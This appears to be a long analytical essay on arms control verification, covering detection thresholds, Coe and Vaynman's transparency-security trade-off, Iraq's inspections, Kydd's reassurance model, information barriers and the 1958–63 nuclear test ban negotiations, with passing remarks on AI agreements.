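The American outline of 1962 followed a similar principle. Finkelstein estimated that its first cuts were so gradual that if one country failed to make them, the other would be at a disadvantage of less than 10 per cent in any one year. This allowed governments to delay the most intrusive inspections, which might expose military secrets, until they had some experience of the treaty.

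Finkelstein also describes the opposite view, that governments should accept strict inspection at once because they will need it eventually and early openness would reduce suspicion. He does not choose between the two views. Strict demands might prevent any agreement, but light inspection might fail to reassure the US Congress even if the military risk was small.

Wiesner's curve assumes that the two sides distrust each other as much at the end of disarmament as at the beginning. It also assumes that only militarily significant violations matter, and that their significance depends on how many weapons remain. Ten secret weapons would be far more significant when 50 weapons remain than when 5,000 do.

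SIPRI thinks the curve is misleading as a general rule, because governments asked for more verification as arsenals grew after 1961, whereas Wiesner's reasoning implies they should have asked for less. This evidence is weaker than it looks. SIPRI itself acknowledges that the United States did not have many more nuclear weapons in 1984 than in 1960, so most of the growth was probably Soviet. Missiles had also become much more accurate, which makes a surprise attack more dangerous and could justify stricter verification at the same number of weapons. SIPRI fairly criticizes the curve for ignoring this and considering only the number of weapons.

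The assumption that distrust stays constant is easier to challenge. An early critic quoted by SIPRI argued that disarmament would either change how states saw each other or stop before it had gone far. SIPRI adds that in psychological experiments, people who had previously cooperated were more likely to trust each other when they later competed. If governments behaved the same way, they might need less inspection near the end than Wiesner expected. But they could not count on this when they signed the treaty, so the curve is a sensible basis for planning between hostile governments, even if it poorly predicts how much inspection they will want 20 years later.

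### Why a ban can be easier to check than a limit

How much certainty governments can get, as opposed to how much they want, depends partly on what the treaty prohibits. A total ban can provide considerably more certainty than a limit.

If a treaty allows a country 200 mobile missiles and the country has 220, a satellite photograph of one missile doesn't prove a violation, because that missile could be one of the legal 200. Unless inspectors have marked the legal missiles in some way, they need to find at least 201 at about the same time. If the treaty bans the missiles completely, one clear photograph is enough.

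Suppose a country has 20 illegal missiles, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing in a satellite photograph during the year. The chance of photographing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Under a ban, one photograph would prove a violation, but under the limit of 200, the satellites would photograph about 11 of the country's 220 missiles, which would not prove that it had exceeded the limit. The country could lower its chance of being caught under a ban by keeping all 20 missiles in one tunnel, because the chances of photographing each one would no longer be independent.

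A ban also closes the legal factories, training courses and test ranges that could hide an illegal programme. Finkelstein expected total prohibitions to be easier to inspect than partial ones in most circumstances, and their violations easier to interpret. He did not think inspection became steadily harder as measures became larger. A promise not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit removes no existing weapons, but he thought it might be harder to inspect than an agreement to scrap every navy.

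Few bans are this simple. Finkelstein asks whether a ban on missiles would also cover parts, launch sites, research and crew training. Many materials also have lawful uses, which is a particular problem for bans on chemical and biological weapons. Civilian nuclear power stations and fuel plants would still need inspection after the last warhead was gone. Abolishing nuclear power would simplify verification, but Fetter says most people would consider this an unreasonable condition.

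When a country goes from a few weapons to none, its violations become easier to prove, but its rivals also have more reason to demand proof that it has complied. Whether a total ban is easier to verify overall depends on what other weapons the parties keep. Under the INF Treaty, a few hidden missiles would have gained the Soviet Union very little, because both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. Under a ban on all nuclear weapons, no other nuclear force would limit the gain from hiding a few. Warheads in storage are also much easier to hide than a working missile force. For such a ban, the greater need for certainty probably outweighs the advantage of violations being easier to prove.

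### What happens after detection

In the formula, L covers everything that happens to a cheat after detection, and inspectors control very little of it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, made this point in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Detection alone does not deter cheating, because a government that expects no serious response has little reason to fear being caught. Finkelstein quotes the British scholar Hedley Bull, who said that information helps control arms only when it reaches people with "the power and will to act upon it".

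It is easy to add this to the model. Let r be the probability that other governments respond effectively to a violation they have detected. If the cheat keeps its gain whenever they do not, cheating stops paying only when

pr > G/(G + L)

When the threshold is 0.8, inspectors who catch 90 per cent of violations will not deter a cheat that expects a response to half of those caught, because 0.9 × 0.5 is 0.45. Even perfect inspection would fail unless the chance of a response was above 80 per cent. Money spent on better sensors would be wasted if the weakness was a reluctance to act on what they found.

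Finkelstein argues that punishment is probably the least convincing reason for responding to a violation. It matters more to show that cheating will not bring an advantage, and to restore the balance if it has. Small violations usually call for small responses. Serious violations could lead to war, and governments would want unambiguous evidence before taking that risk.

That evidence can come from a government's own intelligence as well as from treaty inspectors. Finkelstein expected a government to act if its intelligence convinced it of a serious violation. Intelligence also has an advantage as a deterrent, because a cheat can study the published rules of an inspection system but does not know exactly what foreign spies and satellites can see.

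Responding to a violation becomes harder as arsenals approach zero. A country with 1,550 warheads has time to investigate another country's small violation and can build more warheads if necessary. In a disarmed world, it would have to confront a country with the only nuclear weapons, and other countries might hesitate to help. L could therefore fall just as G rises. With G at 160, a fall in L from 40 to 10 would raise the required probability of detection from 0.8 to about 0.94. The difficulty of responding is probably the most serious problem for complete nuclear disarmament, and better inspection only partly addresses it, by catching violations earlier.

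Fetter suggested several remedies besides inspection. Strong defences against a small nuclear attack would reduce the value of a small hidden force. Reliable promises to defend the victim and punish the violator would make cheating riskier. Either could justify a lower standard of verification, but Fetter admitted in 1996 that neither existed. He declined to say whether one illegal weapon or a hundred would be significant, because that would depend on the political conditions under which countries disarmed. They would probably accept weaker checks if they had come to consider nuclear weapons irrelevant than if they were disarming out of fear.

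### The race to rearm

Even if every country disarmed completely and inspectors could prove it, people would still know how to make nuclear weapons. Schelling argued in the 1960s that countries in a serious crisis might therefore race to rebuild their arsenals. The winner might briefly be able to defeat its rival or stop it from catching up. Fear of losing could lead a government to start rearming early, even if it preferred that everyone stay disarmed.

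The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 allowed for something like this. According to Larkin's *Nuclear Abolition Scenarios* (2000), the plan kept existing American facilities on American soil throughout the transition, so that the United States could take them over and prepare for atomic war if the scheme broke down. That would have given the United States a head start in any race.

One reply is that the ability to rearm could itself prevent a race to rearm. Fetter describes proposals, by the writer Jonathan Schell and others, for disarmed countries to remain able to assemble nuclear weapons within weeks. A country that cheated would then expect any nuclear monopoly to be brief. Schelling also thought that a disarmed world would still need deterrence, and would be more stable if a small head start were not decisive. Others want rearmament to take as long as possible. The physicist Theodore Taylor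 recommended banning civilian as well as military nuclear technology for this reason.

Whether countries are safer staying ready to rearm or giving up all nuclear technology depends on how a rival cheats. Suppose a country would need 8 weeks to build its first weapon if it had stayed ready, and 104 weeks if it had given up the technology. If its rival revealed a hidden stockpile, the rival would have a monopoly for those 8 or 104 weeks, so readiness is safer. But suppose the rival had no stockpile and started building, and inspectors noticed after three weeks. The country would then have only 5 weeks to respond before the rival had a weapon if both had stayed ready, but 101 weeks if neither had, so slow rearmament is safer. Proposals to halt AI development raise the same concern about short response times.

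Fetter notes that readiness also makes verification harder. Inspectors would constantly come across plants, materials and trained staff that a country was allowed to keep, and would have to decide whether it was using them to make weapons. The ban would lose some of its main advantage over a limit. Abolishing the plants as well would give inspectors earlier signs of cheating, but Finkelstein warns that a successful cheater would also gain more, because the countries that obeyed would have no plants left to help them catch up.

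Staying ready for years may also be hard. In September 1961 the Soviet Union ended a moratorium on nuclear tests after preparing in secret, and some Americans wanted any future moratorium to include constant preparations to resume testing. Kennedy said this would not work, particularly in a free society, because leading scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen. Finkelstein suspected that totalitarian governments would find it easier to keep such teams together. If so, two countries with identical plants might not be equally ready to use them.

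## Can verification take the place of trust?

A government that disarms needs reason to expect that its rivals will not secretly rearm. Some writers think inspection can supply that reason by itself. Others think no government will admit inspectors until it trusts the other side a little, and still others think inspection and trust have to grow together.

Kifleyesus-Matschie takes the first view, writing that verification "in no way involves trust". A state accepts some uncertainty about whether its rival is complying. In return it gets a more open rival with smaller forces, and it knows that hiding a violation would be costly.

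According to Kokeyev and Androsov, the Soviet government of the 1950s took the second view, holding that the amount of inspection should depend on how good relations were. An article in IPG-Journal, a German journal of international politics, makes a similar point about the New START Treaty, which required inspections until it expired in February 2026. Those inspections followed decades of negotiation and confidence-building, and other nuclear states still do not allow anything like them.

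By 1990 Kokeyev and Androsov had moved to the third view. They argued that inspection had to serve as the guarantee while confidence was scarce, and that it would also create confidence. They hoped that "verification deterrence" could gradually replace nuclear deterrence.

### Why a good deal can be impossible

Two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman (2019), make the most developed argument on this question in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arming is expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016), so rivals should usually gain by agreeing to do less of it. A state can dispel a rival's fear of secret cheating, the obvious obstacle to such agreements, by letting the rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states so often refuse inspection.

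In the model, state A wants to prevent state B from building a new weapon. In each round, A either takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a settlement of their disputes. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to start arming. An attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds in that round with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, because B wants to use its new bargaining power. A never gets false alarms, and it detects a failed attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors.

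Without a deal, B tries to arm and A either puts up with it or fights, which wastes resources. A deal saves a surplus, S. B agrees not to arm, and A rewards it with better terms. Leaving out the discount on future rewards, B has no reason to cheat secretly if

[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ λG − k

G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B. The left side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that B's cheating is detected. The right side is the expected benefit of cheating. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

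Inspectors may also learn where B's forces are, how weak they are, or which officers might join a coup. If this information is valuable enough, A will do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this, so it will refuse inspections that reveal too much. This security requirement sets a maximum for τ.

The minimum can be higher than the maximum. Suppose λ = 0.2, G = 45, k = 1 and S = 10. The expected profit from cheating is 0.2 × 45 − 1 = 8. The left side of the inequality is 2 + 8τ, so A needs at least a 75 per cent chance of detection. If A's satellites and spies provide only a 35 per cent chance, inspectors have to raise it to at least 75 per cent.

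B could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would again bring it an expected 8. A therefore has to leave B at least 8 of the 10 units the deal saves, and can keep only 2. If inspections give A a military advantage worth more than 2, A will prefer to use it. If each extra 10 percentage points of detection gives A an advantage worth 1 unit, B can safely allow detection to rise from 35 to 55 per cent, but A needs 75. No level of inspection satisfies both, so there is no deal, even though one would save 10 units.

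A less revealing method of inspection could make the deal workable. If each 10 points of detection gave A only 0.4 units, B could allow detection of up to 85 per cent. The acceptable range would be roughly 75 to 85 per cent, or a little narrower in the full model, where inspections also affect how A can punish cheating.

If inspections revealed nothing useful except whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. B could make detection almost certain without revealing anything else of military use. Even if A responded slowly, it would be no worse off than if B had armed without a deal, because the deal only prevents new weapons. The result can't simply be extended to complete disarmament, where the worry is that a disarmed country might respond too late. A country that has dismantled its arsenal is worse off when its rival cheats than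 if it had never signed.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what the treaty limits and what other secrets are kept in the same places. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Making weapons is a small activity that a state could hide at many military bases and pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors would therefore have to visit those bases, where they would see much that the treaty doesn't cover. The 1961 dispute over counting retained forces was a severe case of this problem.

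The model only partly supports the first view of trust. A can rely on detection, so it does not need to trust B. But B has to be confident that A will not exploit what it sees. In the model, B can calculate this because it knows what A would gain. A real government has to guess its rival's intentions, so inspection shifts part of the problem of trust from the inspecting state to the inspected one.

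### Iraq, warships and satellites

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is the most vivid example of the model. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

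The United States had good reason not to rely on its own intelligence. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors learned the truth only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

But more thorough inspection was dangerous for Saddam, because the United States was also trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Almost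 all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman seem too confident in concluding that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off. They assume that the United States acted largely to end the weapons programmes. If it also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, proof that he had disarmed might not have been enough. The evidence that he feared the inspectors is much better than the evidence about what Washington would have done if he had let them in everywhere.

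The second case is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them, and the naval treaties did not require inspections. Aircraft were harder to track because commercial factories could switch to making bombers, and conscription let armies expand quickly. France insisted on inspections for any limits on air or land forces. Britain refused, partly because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers worried that if inspectors revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

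The Allies had already tried intrusive inspection in defeated Germany. Kifleyesus-Matschie considers it a failure, since Germany rearmed almost openly after 1923, and concludes that verification is powerless against determined, organised cheating. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought the inspections worked. Both views could be right, because if Germany was rearming almost openly, the Allies' main failure was probably in how they responded to it.

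During the Cold War, better satellites made some agreements possible without inspectors. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspections on both sides. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that American officials privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their production plants either. Satellites could later count missile silos and submarines reliably, though not the missiles themselves. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks therefore limited launchers, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections.

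These cases cover very different periods and weapons, which makes the argument more persuasive, but Coe and Vaynman did not choose them at random. The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also judge the severity of the trade-off largely from officials' statements, often made while those officials were arguing for or against a deal.

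### Changing what a rival believes

If a government refuses inspectors because it fears its rival's intentions, the rival could try to reduce that fear. In 1962 Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, published a strategy called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side makes a conciliatory move without waiting for an agreement and invites the other to respond. As the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains, each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it. Riskier steps follow only if the other side reciprocates. Osgood had promoted the idea to a Harvard peace group the previous autumn, and *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports his suggestion that the psychology of the arms race could help stop it.

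A small, reversible step is weak evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government could take it too at little risk. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) explains when such gestures should change minds. He assumes that each side is unsure whether the other is trustworthy, and he defines a trustworthy government as one that prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner. Such a government can reassure the other side by taking a risk for cooperation that an untrustworthy one would not take.

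For example, suppose American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the Soviet leaders are trustworthy. A speech about peace costs nothing, so either type of leader would give it, and the estimate should stay at 30 per cent. Now suppose that 80 per cent of trustworthy governments would withdraw an army from a neighbouring country, but only 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones would. If the Soviet leaders withdraw the army, the estimate should rise to

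(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

The step has to require enough sacrifice to deter a hostile government but not be so risky that a friendly one would avoid it too. Scholars disagree about whether governments can usually find such a step. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, note that little empirical work exists on how states reassure each other.

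The same reasoning shows how the United States misread Iraq. Refusing an inspection is good evidence of guilt only if an innocent government would probably have agreed. But a ruler who had no weapons and feared a coup might refuse as often as one who was hiding weapons.

Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions from 1985 onward are the usual test of these theories. In 1985 he began a moratorium on nuclear tests, which was a weak signal by Kydd's standard because he could reverse it. In January 1986 he announced that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection, and in December 1987 he signed the INF Treaty. Kydd gives most weight to the later withdrawals from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe, because a government planning to exploit the West would have been much less likely to make them.

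The order of events counts against the view that trust has to come first. The two governments agreed on inspections before the withdrawals that did most to change American beliefs. The Soviet side had mainly changed its estimate of how much harm inspections would do. Coe and Vaynman report that at a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that inspections would also let Moscow learn about American forces. The chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders outvoted him, having decided that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening the country much.

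Accepting inspectors may also have signaled good intentions, because a government that planned to hide missiles would have had more to lose from inspection. If so, the INF Treaty produced some of the trust that later agreements relied on. But the Soviet Union was also under economic pressure, so it may have made concessions more out of need than good intentions. RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT* questions whether Gorbachev's unilateral steps helped arms control at all. The same new leaders changed Soviet policy on inspection, troops and spending within a few years, so it is hard to tell how much any one step achieved.

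### Inspecting without learning too much

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage and came from the same factory. Opening every missile canister would have shown American inspectors a great deal about the SS-25. American engineers instead developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed, which suggests they watched carefully for any extra disclosure.

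Managed access applies the same idea to whole buildings. The inspected state may cover equipment, turn off computer screens or limit which rooms inspectors enter. It then has to convince them in some other way that nothing forbidden is there. For example, it might let them choose a few rooms at random to inspect, or weigh a covered object to show that it is too light to be banned.

An information barrier keeps the inspector from seeing the measurement itself. To check that an object is a nuclear warhead, a sensor could compare its radiation with an agreed reference. The full reading might reveal the warhead's design, so a sealed computer processes it and shows the inspector only a green light for yes or a red light for no.

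Both sides then have to trust the box. The owner of the warhead has to be sure that it does not store or transmit the reading, and the inspector has to be sure that it is not rigged to show green every time. They can reduce the second problem by building ten identical boxes and letting the inspector choose one to use and nine to take apart. If the owner has rigged one box, the inspector has a 10 per cent chance of choosing it for use and missing the rigging. If the owner has rigged two, the inspector will always find at least one.

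Even a perfect information barrier can only check the object in front of it, so it can confirm that a declared warhead is real but can't find an undeclared one in a tunnel. To find undeclared warheads, inspectors have to search places where the state says there is nothing to inspect, and those searches are the most likely to expose unrelated secrets.

A neutral inspectorate could in principle search more freely and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to believe that it was honest and that neither had infiltrated it, which is harder after the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq. Another option is to accept less inspection at the most sensitive sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for weapons. Critics called this a serious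 gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have refused any deal that covered the bases, since inspecting them could have given the United States a list of targets.

### Is political will the real shortage?

Many critics think that disputes over inspection are mostly symptoms of political problems. An article in IPG-Journal argues that a lack of political will and trust is a greater obstacle than technical problems. For example, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei agreed in 2018 to technical checks by British security agencies and set up a centre in Brussels to show its source code, but many European countries still rejected its 5G equipment for political reasons. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, first asks why adversaries would negotiate at all, and then how to enforce an agreement.

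The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, follows the strategist Colin Gray in arguing that hostile states will not limit the weapons they consider critical to their political goals. On this view, better sensors would not lead such a state to accept limits, and would only add another subject of dispute.

Governments have used demands about verification to block agreements without openly rejecting them. Kifleyesus-Matschie describes the talks on reducing forces in Central Europe, where the Soviet Union had many more troops and little interest in giving up its lead. It insisted that both sides count soldiers and equipment by national technical means alone, which seemed impossible at the time, and the talks made no progress for thirteen years. She also thinks President Reagan's early demands for certainty prevented any superpower agreement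 for six years. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

Statistics on treaties are less helpful, because an agreement may have no oversight either because the parties lacked the will or because it didn't need any. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight and calls this a political choice. Another AMC Insights article finds that some treaties have much weaker or stronger verification than the danger of the weapons would suggest, and attributes this to the politics of the negotiations. But the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspections because spies could count battleships.

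Governments' behavior after a verification problem is solved would be better evidence of whether inspection was the real obstacle. If it was, an agreement should soon become more likely, as happened when satellites made launchers easy to count, but if it was a pretext, the government that complained should find a new objection. Another useful test is whether a government will accept its own inspection proposals, although a refusal is ambiguous. By 1987 American officials were backing away from their own "anytime, anywhere" plan, which they nicknamed "Fruit Loops" because it would have opened even a Kellogg's cereal factory to Soviet inspectors. The original demand may have been partly a bluff, but the United States still signed a treaty with narrower inspections, so by then it evidently wanted an agreement.

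Private records are more reliable than speeches, because officials have less reason to invent a fear of inspectors when only their colleagues are listening. In 1951 a secret CIA estimate concluded that more thorough inspection would uncover more in the Soviet Union but also expose more American secrets. British Cabinet papers and the Iraqi recordings show similar fears. The pattern of a state's refusals can also help show its motive. A state that worries about secrets should resist most at the sites where it keeps them, as Iraq did, whereas one that simply doesn't want a deal should object just as much to harmless visits.

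The INF Treaty is harder to classify, because American engineers were making inspection safer while Soviet politicians were becoming more willing to accept it. It would help to know what the Politburo had heard about the American work on factory monitoring when it overruled Akhromeyev in August 1986. If it had heard nothing, political will probably mattered more to the decision than better inspection methods did.

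## How did a comprehensive test ban become a partial one?

The talks on banning nuclear tests also help us judge whether inspection was the real obstacle, because by early 1963 the two sides looked very close to agreeing on it. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. That August, they and Britain signed a treaty with no inspections, which was possible because it still allowed underground tests.

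Public fear of fallout had started the campaign for a ban. In 1954 Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for all testing to stop. The Soviet package of May 1955 was the first great-power proposal to include a test ban, according to Clemens and Griffiths, and by 1958 Moscow was willing to negotiate one separately. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) contains the declassified American records of the talks that followed. Burr and Montford count 231 American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

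### Telling a test from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the air can be detected from far away. Winds carry its radioactive debris across borders, where aircraft can collect it. The blast sends out low-frequency sound that instruments detect thousands of kilometres away, as well as a pulse of radio waves. Sound from an underwater test travels even further, and satellites can look for the X-rays and gamma rays from a test in space. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, American acoustic sensors detected the first explosion almost at once.

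If the explosion is deep underground, the rock usually traps the debris and muffles the sound, leaving only vibrations in the ground, which earthquakes also cause. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake slides it along a fault. Seismologists can see this difference in a strong signal, but background noise may hide it in a weak one. A distant station can therefore detect a small event without being able to tell whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

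Earthquakes are also roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a government that wants to detect smaller tests has to distinguish them from far more earthquakes. To settle a doubtful case in the 1950s, inspectors would have had to visit the site and look for drilling equipment, disturbed ground or radioactive gas.

### The Geneva experts' scheme

In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when an event needed an inspection. They finished on 21 August, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear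 Test Ban*, and the next day President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating a permanent ban.

Confidence in the Geneva scheme lasted about four months. Just before the moratorium, the United States had held a last series of underground tests, Hardtack II. Air Force analysts concluded from the data that earthquakes would be much harder to identify than the experts had thought, and that the Soviet Union had many more small ones than they had assumed. The White House's science advisers announced the main findings in January 1959. The Soviet delegation called the findings a diversion and refused to discuss them. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, had expected Moscow to see the change in the American assessment as "a breach of faith".

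The new estimate was wrong. Burr and Montford explain that the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists challenged the figures at the time and some Air Force scientists doubted them, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. The Soviet government therefore thought the United States was stalling when it had made an honest mistake, and the US government took a correct objection for obstruction.

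Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and other opponents of a ban also worked on ways to evade one. The most troubling was decoupling, setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that this could greatly reduce the seismic signal. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him in July 1959 that a 100-kiloton test might look like a half-kiloton one. To cover events that small, inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 sites in the Soviet Union every year. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

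The theory of decoupling held up on paper, but digging the cavity would be difficult. A 10-kiloton test needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres. A sphere of that volume is 124 metres across, and if the volume grows in proportion to the explosion, a 100-kiloton test would need one about 267 metres across. The testing country would also have to hide the excavated rock from foreign intelligence. John McCloy, who later negotiated the 1961 disarmament principles, thought the difficulties "almost insurmountable". But Harold Brown, then an adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that decoupling was much easier than people had believed, and that an inspection had only a very small chance of finding proof.

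In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only what it thought a monitoring network could identify. The treaty would cover all tests above ground, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, or about 20 kilotons, while the three powers did joint research on detecting smaller ones. The Soviet Union accepted this on condition that all three also stopped smaller tests during the research. The two sides planned to settle the length of that pause and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

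### Three inspections or seven

Bargaining over the number of inspections went on for three more years. In 1959 American officials had considered 100 a year, and John McCone, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that even this was enough. Later offers were much smaller, according to Burr and Montford's documents and a chronology in TIME.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
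|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number stated | None |

The moratorium ended during the Berlin crisis, between the events in the second and third rows, and the United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists doubts about verification, domestic pressure to test and competition for public approval among the persistent problems in the talks.

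American requests fell mainly because seismology improved. The Pentagon funded a research programme called Vela, which according to Finkelstein had a budget of $60 million in one year. In 1962 Vela found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Air Force had claimed. That July, the American negotiator Arthur Dean reportedly told journalists that monitoring posts inside the Soviet Union might be unnecessary. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Washington corrected him the same day.

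*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) described the American rule as one inspection for every five unidentified seismic events. If Soviet scientists were right that there were no more than 60 such events a year, the United States would accept 12 inspections, and if there were 100, it would want 20. The Soviet negotiator, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected any such ratio and said that distant instruments could identify every test.

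By February 1963 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year. In the US State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), he added that other American information might rule out as many as half of them. One inspection for every five events would mean 8 to 10 inspections a year without that information, or 4 or 5 if it ruled out half the events. The American figure of seven fits neither range. In the ENDC record of the Geneva disarmament conference, the American delegate called it "a forward move to meet the Soviet position", which suggests it was a bargaining offer. President Kennedy had also privately authorised Foster to settle for five.

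The one-in-five ratio was a choice, because seismic data cannot determine how much risk a government should accept. Suppose a country hides five tests among 50 suspicious events, and inspectors pick events at random and recognise any test they reach. Three inspections then have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55 per cent chance. If seismologists can cut the list to 25 events, the chances rise to 50 per cent for three inspections and 84 per cent for seven. Improving seismology this much would therefore help about as much as adding the four inspections in dispute. A single secret test would be harder to catch, since seven inspections would find it only 14 per cent of the time on the longer list.

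Real inspectors would have chosen sites better than this, because they could start with the most suspicious events, but they would have been worse at finding proof once they arrived. Even a few inspections could deter a cheat, who would not know in advance which events the inspectors would choose. *The Harvard Crimson* was therefore wrong to argue in March 1963 that by asking for only seven, the United States had admitted that it hardly needed inspections. The small number does suggest, however, that American officials were relying on deterrence more than on finding every test.

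The Soviet offer of two or three inspections had even less to do with earthquakes. A note to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) quotes Khrushchev's reply that inspection was "not necessary" and that he made the offer solely to reach agreement. He also claimed that Dean had told Kuznetsov the United States would accept two to four. Dean denied this and said he had mentioned only eight to ten, and his interpreter supported him. If Khrushchev believed the lower figure, he must have thought he had accepted an American offer and that Washington had then asked for more inspections. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* records that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman at dinner that the only remaining question was the number of inspections.

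The terms of inspection were also unsettled. Dean could not tell whether the Soviet offer let inspectors visit by right or only by invitation. Khrushchev wanted visits only in earthquake zones, while Kennedy pointed out that a tremor where earthquakes were rare would be the most suspicious kind. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have produced a treaty. A *War on the Rocks* article that uses the dispute as a warning for AI agreements treats the figures of three and seven inspections as political judgements about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept.

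Those judgements reflected real fears. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get observers into the Soviet Union, so the Soviet complaint about spying had some basis. Kennedy needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where conservatives thought his terms were too soft, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, thought undetected Soviet tests were a smaller risk than having no test ban, but he had not persuaded the senators whose votes Kennedy needed.

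### A treaty without inspectors

McCone had suggested in January 1959 that the United States ban tests in the atmosphere and leave underground tests until later. Dulles thought this politically impossible, because Moscow could break off the talks and blame Washington. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, was concerned that new nuclear powers could develop their weapons underground. Western governments did offer limited treaties in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev held out for a complete ban.

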